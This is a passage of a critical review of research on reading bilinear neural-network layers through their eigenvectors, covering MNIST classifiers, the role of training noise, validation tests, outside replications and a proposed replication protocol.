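The earlier paper instead searched the other model for the best match to each eigenvector. The similarity was about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit, and between 0.5 and 0.6 when the other model was only 30 wide. This test is more lenient because it takes the highest of many similarities. Two random patterns of 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so even 0.5 is well above chance. But strokes in the middle of an image overlap more than random patterns do, so the similarity between eigenvectors for different digits would be a fairer baseline.

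### Why the training noise matters

These results depend on how the model was trained, especially on the noise added to its inputs. Without noise, the top eigenvectors have their largest values on a few stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this is overfitting, meaning that the model has learned accidental details of its training images. Pixels near the edge are dark in almost every image, so a large weight on one of them affects only the few images where it is lit. The model can use that weight to classify those images correctly.

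If p is the pattern in pixels and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the noise shifts the match pᵀx by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the length of p. A large weight on an edge pixel increases ‖p‖, so it makes the match less reliable on every image while helping on very few. Training therefore tends to remove such weights.

Adding noise changes accuracy only slightly. As Pearce and colleagues raised the noise in steps from 0 to 1, test accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.1%, stayed there for one more step, and then fell to 97.8% and 97.2%. In the earlier paper, noise alone raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, and adding weight decay returned it to its original level. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the eigenvectors will be readable. The earlier paper concludes that many sets of weights perform equally well, and that regularisation (training techniques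 that discourage overfitting) may help to find the readable ones.

Pearce and colleagues tried several other techniques, including dropout, which switches off a random share of the activations at each training step.

| Change to training | Effect on the patterns | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise on every pixel | Cleaner and more digit-like; stray edge pixels disappear | Slightly higher accuracy at moderate levels |
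| Random pixels set to black or white | Less readable than with Gaussian noise | Lower accuracy than with Gaussian noise |
| Noise in smooth patches (Perlin noise) | Stray edge pixels remain | Worst of the three kinds of input noise |
| Noise on the activations | None measurable | None measurable |
| Weight decay | Little | Fewer eigenvalues of any size |
| Dropout, even above 0.5 | Little; overfitting remains | |
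| Shifting images by up to 7 pixels | Smoother; the same pattern recurs at several positions | More eigenvalues of any size; accuracy about 97% |
| Rotating images by up to 40 degrees | Broader strokes; edge patches remain unless there is also noise | Accuracy about 97.5% |
| Blurring images | Slightly smoother; edge patches remain unless there is also noise | Accuracy 97.0% without noise, 97.8% with it |

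Only noise that was independent from pixel to pixel cleaned up the edges. Smooth noise may have failed because it gives neighbouring pixels almost the same random value. In a pattern whose neighbouring pixels have opposite signs, most of that noise cancels, so training would do little to remove the pattern.

The paper's main text says that more noise leaves fewer important eigenvectors, but measurements in an appendix show the opposite. The number of important eigenvectors is measured there by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values and dividing by the sum of their squares. Four equal eigenvalues give 4, while one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0.1 give about 1.6, so the result works as a count that mostly ignores small values. Depending on the settings, this count ranged from very few to about 180. Weight decay lowered it and noise raised it. The same measure applied to pixels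 showed that noise concentrated the top five eigenvectors on fewer pixels. The appendix is the better evidence, and it implies that the short list of important eigenvalues comes from weight decay, while the clean pictures come from noise.

The two papers also report different effects of weight decay, which removed fine speckle from the pictures in the earlier paper but left them much the same in the later one. The models differed in width, batch size and where the noise was added, so both observations could be correct.

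### Is it the architecture or the noise?

Noise has a similar effect on ordinary networks. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU networks to reconstruct small colour photographs from noisy copies. As they increased the noise, fewer neurons responded to any one image, and the weights of many neurons came to resemble the edge detectors in the visual cortex. They also mention older networks that learned to remove noise from MNIST digits and had weights that look like stroke detectors. So finding strokes in the weights is not in itself an argument for bilinear layers.

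The comparison is imperfect because a bilinear layer lacks the ReLU threshold that Bricken and colleagues use to explain their result. They argue that a neuron whose input is far below zero passes on no noise, so training keeps most neurons off most of the time. Their networks also reconstructed images, which requires information about every part of the picture, whereas a classifier can ignore most of it.

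Unlike a ReLU layer, a bilinear layer does make it possible to say exactly what each pattern contributes to a score. This is just as true of the model trained without noise. Its eigenvectors are ugly because the model really does rely on stray pixels, and Pearce and colleagues could diagnose the overfitting from the weights for that reason. (They later used those same pixels to fool the model.)

The eigenvectors therefore give the output exactly because of the architecture, but they are readable mostly because of the noise. *Weight-based interpretability*, the summary that Pearce and colleagues wrote for a general audience, credits the bilinear layer with "very interpretable structure from the weights alone" and leaves out the role of the noise. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) applied the same procedure to a gated layer with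 a different activation function. That layer's most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, although they no longer give the output exactly. The patterns therefore seem to depend more on the data and the training than on the precise form of the layer.

### Explaining two predictions

The same eigenvectors can explain why the model classified a particular image as it did. Each digit's score is the sum of λ(vᵀEx)² over all 512 eigenvectors, so sorting these terms shows which patterns mattered most. Pearce and colleagues did this for two test images.

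The first is a badly drawn 5 that the model classified correctly. It also looks somewhat like a 6 and an 8, and the positive terms for all three digits were about equally strong. But the strongest negative term for the 5 was only −0.72, compared with −2.09 and −2.51 for the other two digits. The model got the right answer mainly because the image contained strokes that count against a 6 and an 8.

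The second image is a 2 that the model misclassified as a 7. Its top stroke is fairly straight, and the stroke below is steeper than in most 2s. The eigenvectors for 2 respond mainly to a curved top and a line along the bottom, and this image had only part of each. The strongest positive term was 4.67 for the 7 and below 2 for both the 2 and the 8. The negative terms were all smaller than 1 in magnitude and had little effect. If this explanation is right, a rounder top or a longer bottom line would have helped the model classify the image correctly, which could be tested by editing the image.

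These are two selected examples, and describing the first as "suppression" needs some care. The model turns its ten scores into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering the scores for 6 and 8 has the same effect on the prediction as raising the other eight by the same amount. Adding the same quadratic function to all ten scores would also leave every prediction unchanged, but it could change every digit's eigenvectors. Weight decay tends to keep any such shared part small, and subtracting the average of the ten interaction matrices from each of them removes it. An even cleaner way to study why the model chose 7 over 2 would be to decompose the difference between those two digits' matrices. Pearce and colleagues take this approach in a separate task with two classes.

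### Contrasts shared by several digits

The higher-order SVD can find such contrasts without anyone specifying which digits to compare. The strongest direction that Pearce and colleagues found roughly separates vertical from horizontal lines, with 1, 4 and 7 on one side and mainly 5 on the other. An image that matches this direction's positive eigenvectors therefore raises the scores of the digits on one side and lowers those on the other. The second direction depends mostly on the top half of the image and separates digits by whether the top stroke begins or ends on the left or the right.

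Both directions contrast some digits with others, which suggests that a part shared by all ten scores does not dominate the weights. But one or two contrasts do not fully describe the classifier. The second direction is nearly as strong as the first, with a singular value of 0.56 compared with 0.63. Some directions mostly concern a single digit, such as 5 or 6, and the weaker ones pick out parts of digits that Pearce and colleagues found hard to describe.

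## How to check that the reading is correct

A picture that looks like part of a digit is weak evidence that the classifier works the way the picture suggests. Eigenvectors describe a layer exactly whether its weights are trained or random.

Several common interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this failure to a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for testing so many regions at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that ordinary SAEs scored about as well on interpretability as versions in which some weights stayed at or near random values.

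The eigenvectors of an untrained digit classifier would look like static, so strokes in the eigenvectors show that training has changed the weights. But the strokes could appear whatever the network does with them, because training changes the embedding roughly by adding and subtracting multiples of the training images, which makes its patterns partly out of digits.

### Truncation

The easiest check is to delete every eigenvector that hasn't been interpreted and run the reduced model. If accuracy falls sharply, the interpretation has left out something important. With only ten eigenvectors per digit, the digit classifiers lost less than 1% accuracy, so the readable patterns play more than a minor part in their answers.

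Deleting the interpreted eigenvectors and keeping the others makes the check stricter. If the model still works, it has a second way of doing the task that the interpretation doesn't cover. Comparing the reduced and full models image by image also makes the check stricter, because a good reduced model should reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

Truncation can't show that a description of the patterns is correct. In the earlier example of two overlapping detectors, neither neuron detected the top eigenvector's pattern. Measuring accuracy on ordinary test images would also miss a small term that matters only for rare inputs, such as those containing a hidden trigger. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), an analysis of transformers, gives a similar warning in its title.

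### Comparison with random weights

Every matrix has a largest eigenvalue, so one needs to know how large it would be by chance. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard baseline. If the entries of a large symmetric matrix are random and, apart from the symmetry, independent, nearly all its eigenvalues lie between plus and minus twice their root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares).

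Suppose an interaction matrix has 512 eigenvalues, one equal to 0.15 and the rest equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Their root mean square is 0.012, so the random range ends at twice that, 0.024, and the top eigenvalue is about six times larger than this limit. If the eigenvalues were instead spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15, the random range would end at 0.17, and the same top eigenvalue would fall inside it.

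The largest eigenvalue of a random matrix varies a little, so a value just past the end of the range could be due to chance. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) allows for this variation. It also points out that the eigenvectors of a random matrix are spread over many coordinates, so an eigenvector concentrated on a few is another sign of structure. Pearce and colleagues compared one feature of a language model with a random symmetric matrix whose entries had the same spread. The feature's two main eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, were clear outliers.

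Shuffling the entries within each weight matrix and computing the interaction matrix again gives a fairer baseline for a bilinear layer than a random symmetric matrix does. Each neuron adds a table of rank two at most, so a layer with ten neurons has no more than 20 nonzero eigenvalues even before training, a limit that a random symmetric matrix doesn't have. Shuffling keeps the architecture and the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. It also takes little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates that 20 randomised versions are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

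Comparing against shuffled weights does not show whether the pictures come from the task or only from the training images. Training another network on the same images with randomly permuted labels can test this. If its eigenvectors show the same strokes, the strokes are weak evidence of how the original model tells digits apart. Pearce and colleagues do not report this comparison for their digit classifiers, though it would be useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends testing with both randomised weights and permuted labels for methods that score the importance of each input, but describes these tests as necessary but not sufficient.

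Structure can also be undesirable, as with the stray edge pixels in the classifier trained without noise.

### A task with a known answer

A baseline can show that a pattern isn't accidental, but checking whether an interpretation is right is easier with a network whose task someone else already knows. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, by Stephen Casper, looks back on two puzzles from 2023 that used such networks. In each, contestants received a trained network and had to find the hidden rule behind its training labels.

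The first network sorted MNIST images into two classes. The rule added up the absolute pixel differences between each image and a target image, a handwritten 1. Images with a small or large total were labeled 1, and those in between were labeled 0. An image with a large total is close to the target's complement, the same picture with light and dark swapped. Pearce and colleagues call the classes True and False and describe the rule as high cosine similarity to the target or its complement, which is close to Casper's version but not identical.

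Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, solved the puzzle on Casper's original network, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They had the MNIST images but not the labels, and several hints, including the target image. They ran the network on the images and plotted the activations of a layer of 200 neurons along the two main directions of variation. The points formed a V, with the images labelled 0 at its corner. They then generated images that excite each neuron, and many of these looked like a 1 or an inverted 1. The target lay at the far end of one arm of the V, and its complement lay along the other.

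They found a formula by trial and error. It multiplies each pixel of the image by the target's pixel minus ½ and adds up the results to get a score s. The label is 0 if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and 1 otherwise. The formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. If every pixel of the target is either fully dark or fully light, s determines the total difference in Casper's rule, so the two rules are equivalent.

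They also tested their account of the neurons. They first set the "inverted 1" neurons to zero, but this failed because the neurons' activations are normally negative, so the change switched them on. A better test replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Between 93% and 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

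Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the task instead. To explain the difference between the two scores, they subtracted the interaction matrix for False from the one for True and computed the eigenvectors of the result. The difference matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, about 0.19, and the next largest was 0.04 in absolute value. The main eigenvector showed the target in one colour and its surroundings in the other. The remaining eigenvectors fitted details of the training set and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

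A target of four pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0), shows why one eigenvector can cover both halves of the rule. Its complement is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½). The eigenvector's dot product is 1 with the target and −1 with the complement, so both give 1 when squared. The image (1, 0, 1, 0), which shares one active pixel with each, gives zero.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula shows why this task needed biases. The sign of (s + 17,305)(s + 7,762) gives the label, because the product is negative when s is between −17,305 and −7,762 and positive outside that range. A single bilinear neuron with biases can compute this product. Without biases, only s² is left, which has no threshold and is never negative. Pearce and colleagues found that models without biases used other quadratic patterns instead, which generalised poorly.

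Pearce and colleagues rightly stress that their method needed neither the dataset nor a hint, unlike the earlier solution, but the comparison makes the method look better than it should. The method doesn't work on Casper's original network, so they trained a new one, in an architecture that suits the rule unusually well. They also knew the answer when they looked at the eigenvector. The result shows that the method can recover a rule of this form from a bilinear network that has learned it, but not that it would have solved the original puzzle.

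Someone can also find the correct answer without examining the network's internals. Casper regrets giving out the target image, because one person used it to find the rule just by experimenting with the model. Failing to recover the rule also doesn't always mean that an interpretation is bad. In the second puzzle, a small transformer classified pairs of whole numbers with about 97% accuracy, but apparently by interpolating between nearby training examples. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked and argued that nobody could feasibly recover the original rule from it. Casper accepted this as a solution, with reservations.

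### An intervention predicted from the weights

Most networks have no known rule to compare with, but one can still use the weights to predict how changing the input will affect the output. Pearce and colleagues did this with adversarial masks, which are patterns added to an image to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. If an eigenvector really raises the score for 3, adding the right pattern to images of other digits should make the classifier label many of them as 3s.

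Pearce and colleagues built the masks with the pseudoinverse, because the eigenvector itself would also excite overlapping eigenvectors for other digits. Take v₁ = (1, 0) for the digit 3 and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for the digit 8. Adding v₁ to an image would also raise its match with v₂ by 0.6, so the score for 8 might go up too. The pseudoinverse masks avoid this:

| Mask | Change in match with v₁ | Change in match with v₂ |
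|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |

The masks have length 1.25 instead of 1 because part of each mask cancels its match with the other pattern. The masks get longer as the patterns overlap more, and at a cosine similarity of 0.9 they would have length 2.3. The cancelling also changes how the masks look. Pearce and colleagues calculated masks from a set of ten positive eigenvectors, and the mask for 3 did not resemble a 3 even though its eigenvector did.

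Because the match is squared, a mask works better on some images than on others. Adding the first mask at double strength to an image whose match with v₁ is 1 raises the match to 3 and makes the term nine times as large. If the match starts at −1, it ends at 1 and the term doesn't change.

As a control, Pearce and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each mask. In a model trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15, the masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3 lowered accuracy significantly more than the shuffled ones and led the model to misclassify more images as 3s. The damage therefore depended on the pattern of the masks, not just their magnitude. But shuffled masks look like random speckle, which this model had been trained to ignore. A stricter control would be an unrelated smooth pattern of the same magnitude.

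They also attacked a model trained without noise, using only pixels at the outer edge of the image. These masks again had a stronger effect than random ones, which confirms that the model relied on the stray pixels visible in its eigenvectors. This attack is not entirely data-free, because the masks covered only pixels that were active in less than 1% of samples, and finding those pixels requires the dataset. However, anyone who knows what MNIST looks like could guess that the edges are usually dark.

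In a model with one bilinear layer, the algebra gives the exact effect of a mask on each eigenvector's term. Running the model on real images shows whether the total effect is large enough to change the answer, but doesn't test whether someone has described the eigenvector correctly. To test the claim that an eigenvector for the digit 5 detects the top stroke, one could draw that stroke on other digits and check whether the eigenvector's term grows as predicted, then repeat the test with an equally large stroke elsewhere.

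### Signs that a reading has failed

- **Truncation:** the model's answers change a lot when only the interpreted eigenvectors remain, or hardly change when those eigenvectors are removed.
- **Random baseline:** shuffled weights give equally large eigenvalues, or a network trained on permuted labels gives the same pictures.
- **Known answer:** the network follows the known rule on new images, but the main eigenvectors show something else.
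- **Intervention:** a control pattern of the same size does as much damage as the mask, or the misclassified images don't move towards the predicted digit.

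## Repeating the results independently

Pearce and colleagues released their training settings, random seeds, and code that regenerates each of their figures, so rerunning the digit experiments should take little effort. But no outside group appears to have published a full rerun. Two outside teams have used parts of the method for their own purposes, and most other follow-up work shares an author with the original paper. People who developed a method know unwritten details that make it work and have a stake in its success, so their later successes are weaker evidence that others would get the same results.

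### Who has done what

The original authors are Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms, Alice Rigg, Jose Oramas and Lee Sharkey. Jason Abohwo of Yale and Thomas Mosen of EPFL in Lausanne, who were not part of that group, applied the eigenvector procedure to a new kind of gated layer in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*. The machine learning conference ICML also lists this work under an earlier title, *Weight-Based Interpretability with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, with almost the same abstract, so the two titles count as one attempt. The other outside team, Nema, Sharma and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, compared bilinear networks with ordinary ones on arithmetic and other artificial tasks in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026).

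Rigg co-wrote two of the extensions. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) studies agents that play video games. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) approximates a ReLU network by a quadratic function and computes that function's eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues thank Narmeen Oozeer and Nora Belrose for comments on their draft, so these two weren't complete outsiders either. Dooms and Oramas went on to study deeper networks.

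| Work | Authors shared with the original | Networks | Original finding it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abohwo and Mosen | None | Gated layer with a new activation, on digits and clothing | Readable eigenvectors, few large eigenvalues |
| Nema and colleagues | None | Bilinear, gated and ordinary networks on artificial tasks | None directly |
| Oozeer and colleagues | Rigg | Bilinear convolutions in game-playing agents | A few eigenvectors are enough |
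| Belrose and Rigg | Rigg | Quadratic approximation of a ReLU digit classifier | Readable eigenvectors |
| Dooms and colleagues | Dooms, Oramas | Three-layer bilinear network on photographed house numbers | Readable patterns, few needed |

Neither outside team repeated the truncation test, the comparison of bilinear models trained from different random starts, the training runs with and without noise, the adversarial masks, or Casper's puzzle. Nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the language-model results.

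Belrose and Rigg's work supports one part of the original account. They followed a ReLU classifier through a long training run and found that the top eigenvector of its quadratic approximation for the digit 3 was easiest to recognise between roughly 4,000 and 16,000 steps. After that, the network began to overfit and artefacts appeared in the eigenvector. This is further evidence that readable digit patterns depend on training and don't require a bilinear layer.

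### A gate that is almost bilinear

Abohwo and Mosen wanted readable eigenvectors without the drawbacks of bilinear layers, which in some settings perform worse than SwiGLU and need more data to reach the same performance. They began with the squared activation, x². Its slope is 2x, so a neuron close to zero barely learns, while one with a large value gets very large updates. To fix both problems they proposed

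g(x) = ((|x| + c)² − c²) / (1 + (λ|x|)^p)^(1/p).

When c and λ are both zero, this is x² again. The numerator multiplies out to x² + 2c|x|, so a positive c gives the function some slope near zero. The denominator grows with x, so for large x the function grows roughly linearly instead of quadratically.

For use inside a gated layer, they divided out one factor of |x| and put the sign back. With p = 1, the result is the activation they call signed quadratic shrink (SQS):

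σ(v) = (v − c·sgn(v)) / (1 + λ|v|),

where sgn(v) is 1 if v is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. The layer computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx). Strictly, dividing g by |x| would give +2c where the published gate has −c. This hardly matters in practice, because they set c to 0.01. They set λ to 0.5, which gives these values:

| v | Bilinear gate | SQS gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
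| 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.67 |

The SQS gate never exceeds 2, however large v becomes, so the layer is close to bilinear only when the entries of Vx are small.

Abohwo and Mosen found eigenvectors by ignoring σ and decomposing the interaction matrices of W and V. They trained one-layer classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 20 epochs with the original optimiser, learning rate and batch size, but added more input noise (a standard deviation of 1.0) and used a tenth of the weight decay. The top eigenvectors were recognisable as digits and garments. For each of the five digits whose eigenvalues they plotted, the first few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. This is the best outside evidence that the pictures are not an artefact of the original code.

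Abohwo and Mosen also compared these eigenvectors with those of a plain bilinear layer, averaging over five runs. The cosine similarity never fell below 0.5 and was 0.95 or more for the most important eigenvectors. That is surprisingly high, because Pearce and colleagues found only 0.8 to 0.9 between bilinear models, so two different architectures seem to agree better than two models with the same architecture. The heavier noise could explain this, as could starting both networks from the same random weights or searching for the best match to each eigenvector instead of comparing by rank. Abohwo and Mosen don't specify the starting weights or the matching rule, and they don't report the similarity between two of their own bilinear runs, which is needed for a proper comparison.

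A bigger gap is that they don't test how well the eigenvectors predict the layer's output, now that the prediction is no longer exact. If both branches of a neuron equal 4, the quadratic formula gives 16 and the SQS neuron gives about 5.3. This might be harmless if all ten scores shrink by similar amounts. It would be easy to check by recomputing the scores from the eigenvectors and counting how often the predicted digit changes. Until someone does this, we know that SQS preserves the pictures of the eigenvectors, but not whether the eigenvectors still explain the layer's output.

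The case for SQS also depends on performance. For the image tasks, Abohwo and Mosen trained two-layer networks and averaged five runs. For language they trained four-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These are the results at the end of training:

| Activation on the gate | MNIST loss | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | TinyStories loss |
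|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 0.143 | 97.80% | 0.567 | 84.61% | 1.907 |
| ReLU | 0.131 | 97.70% | 0.532 | 84.22% | 1.902 |
| GeLU | 0.068 | 97.89% | 0.360 | 86.81% | 1.906 |
| SwiGLU | 0.073 | 97.80% | 0.361 | 86.77% | 1.904 |
| SQS | 0.083 | 97.85% | 0.389 | 86.16% | 1.902 |

The clearest support comes from Fashion-MNIST, where SQS closed most of the gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU in both loss and accuracy. On MNIST, SQS had a much lower loss than the bilinear layer, but the two differed in accuracy by only five test images out of 10,000. Abohwo and Mosen write at one point that SQS finished with the lowest MNIST loss, but GeLU and SwiGLU had lower losses in the results they report.

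The TinyStories losses are too close together to show which method is best. All five lie within 0.005 of each other, and Abohwo and Mosen mention averaging over runs only for the image tasks. They also give the length of training as 3 epochs in one place and 20 in another. The models were only 128 numbers wide and wrote mostly nonsense. A story from the SQS model includes the line "she was legs and loved to reach ships". Good performance at this size is weak evidence of how larger language models would perform.

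SQS adds little computing time. In the largest layer timed, one training step took 16.1 milliseconds with SQS, 17.0 with SwiGLU and 16.7 with no activation. An extra operation can't save time, so the differences probably come from how efficiently each version was programmed.

### Tasks made of products

Nema and colleagues instead tested whether networks that multiply keep the independent parts of a task separate, so that someone could later remove one part without damaging the others. Removing a learned ability this way is called unlearning. If the networks do this, bilinear layers would be easier to edit as well as to read.

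Their theoretical argument covers an idealised case, in which training adjusts an interaction matrix Q, written as UVᵀ, to reduce its squared distance from a target matrix. The target is a sum of outer products with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. If Q is already built from the same patterns, with strengths c₁, c₂ and so on, then training in very small steps changes each strength by

dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

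where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how much of U and V lies along pattern i. No other pattern appears in the equation. Each strength moves towards its own target, and setting one target to zero removes that pattern alone. The weak point is the "if". Finding the right patterns is the hard part of learning, and the argument assumes that small starting weights take care of it.

In their fairest experiment, Nema and colleagues split the input into three blocks of 16 numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The target is one product of x₁ and x₂ plus another product of x₂ and x₃, and the aim is to make a network forget the first product. Because both products use x₂, a network could easily mix them in the same neurons. They gave the same input to a bilinear and a ReLU network, each with 64 neurons and the same optimiser and sparsity penalty. Most of the active bilinear neurons specialised in one product, while most ReLU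 neurons responded to all three blocks. Deleting neurons removed nearly all of the first product from the bilinear network and kept over 90% of its performance on the second. In the ReLU network, performance on both products fell together. They repeated the deletion test with three random seeds.

The difference is real, but the task favours the bilinear network, because a single bilinear neuron can compute a simple product of this kind exactly, whereas a ReLU network needs many neurons to approximate it. The experiment shows that bilinear layers separate the parts of a bilinear task, but not what they do with images or language. Nema and colleagues say their results may not extend to "unstructured perceptual tasks".

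Their other experiments include SwiGLU, GeGLU (the same design with GeLU), and networks that replace ReLU with tanh or sigmoid, two S-shaped activation functions.

| Task and measure | Bilinear network | ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks |
|---|---|---|
| Learn two perpendicular products, then forget one: strength of the other (ideal 60) | About 60 | About 30 |
| Addition modulo 97: entropy of the frequencies used (4.57 for the table of correct answers) | About 3.5 | Below 2 for ReLU and sigmoid; high for tanh |
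| Multiplication modulo 97: dimensions holding 90% of the table | About 25 | More |
| Next position on a circle of 400: steps before accuracy drops | About 80 | Fewer than 10 |
| Rotation in three dimensions: length of the state over 200 steps | Stays near 1 | Drifts |
| Area-preserving flow: area of a unit square | Stays near 1 | Grows |

The networks compared here differ in more than their nonlinearity, which makes these numbers less decisive than they look. When a task has two inputs, a and b, the bilinear network sends a to one branch and b to the other, and multiplies the results. Every other network gets a and b joined into one list. An ordinary bilinear layer would also receive the joined list, so it could produce a² and b² as well as ab. The version tested here can only produce ab, which gives it a large hint about the answer. Nema and colleagues also say the networks have matching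 parameter counts, but the formulas and widths they list for modular arithmetic give the gated layers twice as many weights as the bilinear one.

In the circle task, the bilinear network's wiring makes it linear from the embedding to the final scores. Its second input is a label for the function to apply, and there is only one function, so multiplying by the label is the same as multiplying by a constant. The network's success therefore can't be evidence for multiplication. The measure is also unusual, and mostly reflects how confident each network is. Nema and colleagues turned each network's probabilities into a table and multiplied the table by itself k times, so any spread in the probabilities builds up. A ReLU network whose top answer is the correct next position for all 400 starting points would never go wrong if one fed that answer back in instead.

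A different problem with the entropy measure is that a network that never makes a mistake can score much lower than a table of the correct answers. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 modulo 97 is 13. To add a and b, a network can sum a few waves for each candidate answer k. Each wave has the form cos(2πw(a + b − k)/97), where the whole number w is its frequency. Every wave reaches its maximum when k is the right answer, so a few frequencies are enough. The entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its output over the possible frequencies. A table with 1 for each correct answer and 0 elsewhere uses 97 frequency components equally, which gives ln 97, or 4.57. A network with five equally strong waves uses only ten components, since each wave counts twice, and scores ln 10, or 2.3.

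Nema and colleagues interpret the low score of the ReLU networks as memorisation of a few frequencies. But they set training to stop early only at 99.9% accuracy on pairs the network hadn't seen, and a network that passes this test has done more than memorise its training data. Using few frequencies arguably makes a network easier to interpret. The task requires only that the right answer get the highest score, and does not reward using all the frequencies equally.

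The first row of the table compares different measurements. For the bilinear network, Nema and colleagues computed the strength of each product from the weights. For the others, they fed in the product's two patterns and recorded the output. The correct output for that input is 60, while a typical training target is about 2, so the ReLU network has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. A network that multiplies has an obvious advantage when the target is a product. The rotation task has a subtler flaw, which is that the rule that generated its training data lengthens the state slightly at every step. At an angular speed of 1, following the rule exactly for 200 steps would make the state 28% longer, so a perfect learner would not quite stay at length 1.

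The SwiGLU and GeGLU results are the best reply to these objections. These networks received the same joined inputs as the ReLU networks, yet they behaved much more like the bilinear network on the forgetting, circle, rotation and flow tasks, so multiplication probably helps on tasks like these. Nema and colleagues also got similar results for arithmetic modulo 113, and they ran the rotation and flow tasks with five seeds. But none of these experiments repeats the finding that a digit classifier has a few readable eigenvectors.

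### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

Oozeer and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. They simplified IMPALA, a standard convolutional design for game-playing agents, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones. On the easy levels of four games from ProcGen, a suite of randomly generated video games, the bilinear agents scored as well as the ReLU agents and sometimes better.

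A bilinear convolution slides two filters over the image and multiplies their results at each position. The interaction matrix therefore covers one small patch instead of the whole image. A patch of 3 by 3 positions with 16 channels (numbers per position) contains 144 numbers, so the matrix is 144 by 144. Its eigenvectors are small filters, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters. The layer applies each one at every position, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue.

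Their agent plays a mouse searching a maze for cheese. To get an output direction, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the network's activations) on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one fixed position and 2,000 without. They used an SVD to split the probe into spatial patterns and channel patterns, then decomposed the preceding bilinear layer towards the strongest channel pattern. The top positive eigenfilter responded to many parts of the maze but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter cancelled much of the response to everything else. Together the two filters worked as a cheese detector, much like the two eigenvectors of the AND gate.

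That pattern accounted for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and 16 patterns were needed to account for 90%. The probes were nearly perfect on the output of each block. They did much worse on what the bilinear convolution added to that output, scoring between 0 and 69%. Much of the information about the cheese therefore seems to bypass the layers that the method decomposes.

Oozeer and colleagues then deleted eigenfilters and tested the agent in 20 mazes. Keeping two per channel restored its full performance. The algebra guarantees this result, so it doesn't support the low-rank claim. Each channel in these layers is a single bilinear neuron, whose interaction matrix has rank at most two, so keeping two eigenfilters keeps everything. They note that single channels have only two nonzero eigenvalues and that one can learn little from them. The final layers give better evidence.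 There, each action's score combines many neurons and has many sizeable eigenvalues, yet the agent solved nearly all the mazes with one eigenvector per action.

Their most important result for replication is negative. They report "significant challenges" in interpreting the units without data, and the images that most strongly activated an eigenvector tended to be uninformative. They got a readable result only after using data to train a probe, so their reading is feature-anchored. The more likely explanation for the difficulty is that the inputs to a middle layer aren't pixels. Inexperience is an unlikely one, since Rigg had helped to develop the original method.

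### A protocol for a fair replication

The original claim has three parts that someone could test separately. First, in a bilinear classifier trained with input noise, a few eigenvectors per digit account for most of the accuracy. Second, these eigenvectors recur when training starts from different random weights. Third, people can tell what the network responds to by looking at them.

1. Run the released code and compare the figures. This catches reporting mistakes, but any error in the code will reappear.
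2. Write new code from the published description, with the same width, optimiser, weight decay and noise. Where the description is ambiguous, as with the size of the noise, try each interpretation and publish all the results. State in advance whether the decomposition uses pixels or embedded images, and how it matches eigenvectors between models.
3. Train at least ten models from different random weights. Five models give ten pairs to compare and ten give 45, although the pairs overlap and aren't independent evidence. Report every run, including those with ugly eigenvectors.
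4. When comparing architectures, change only the nonlinearity. Feed the same input to both branches, match the number of weights, and tune the learning rate for each network separately. Then measure every network in the same way. One option is to fit a quadratic function to the outputs of all of them, as Belrose and Rigg did for ReLU, instead of reading one network's weights and another's outputs.
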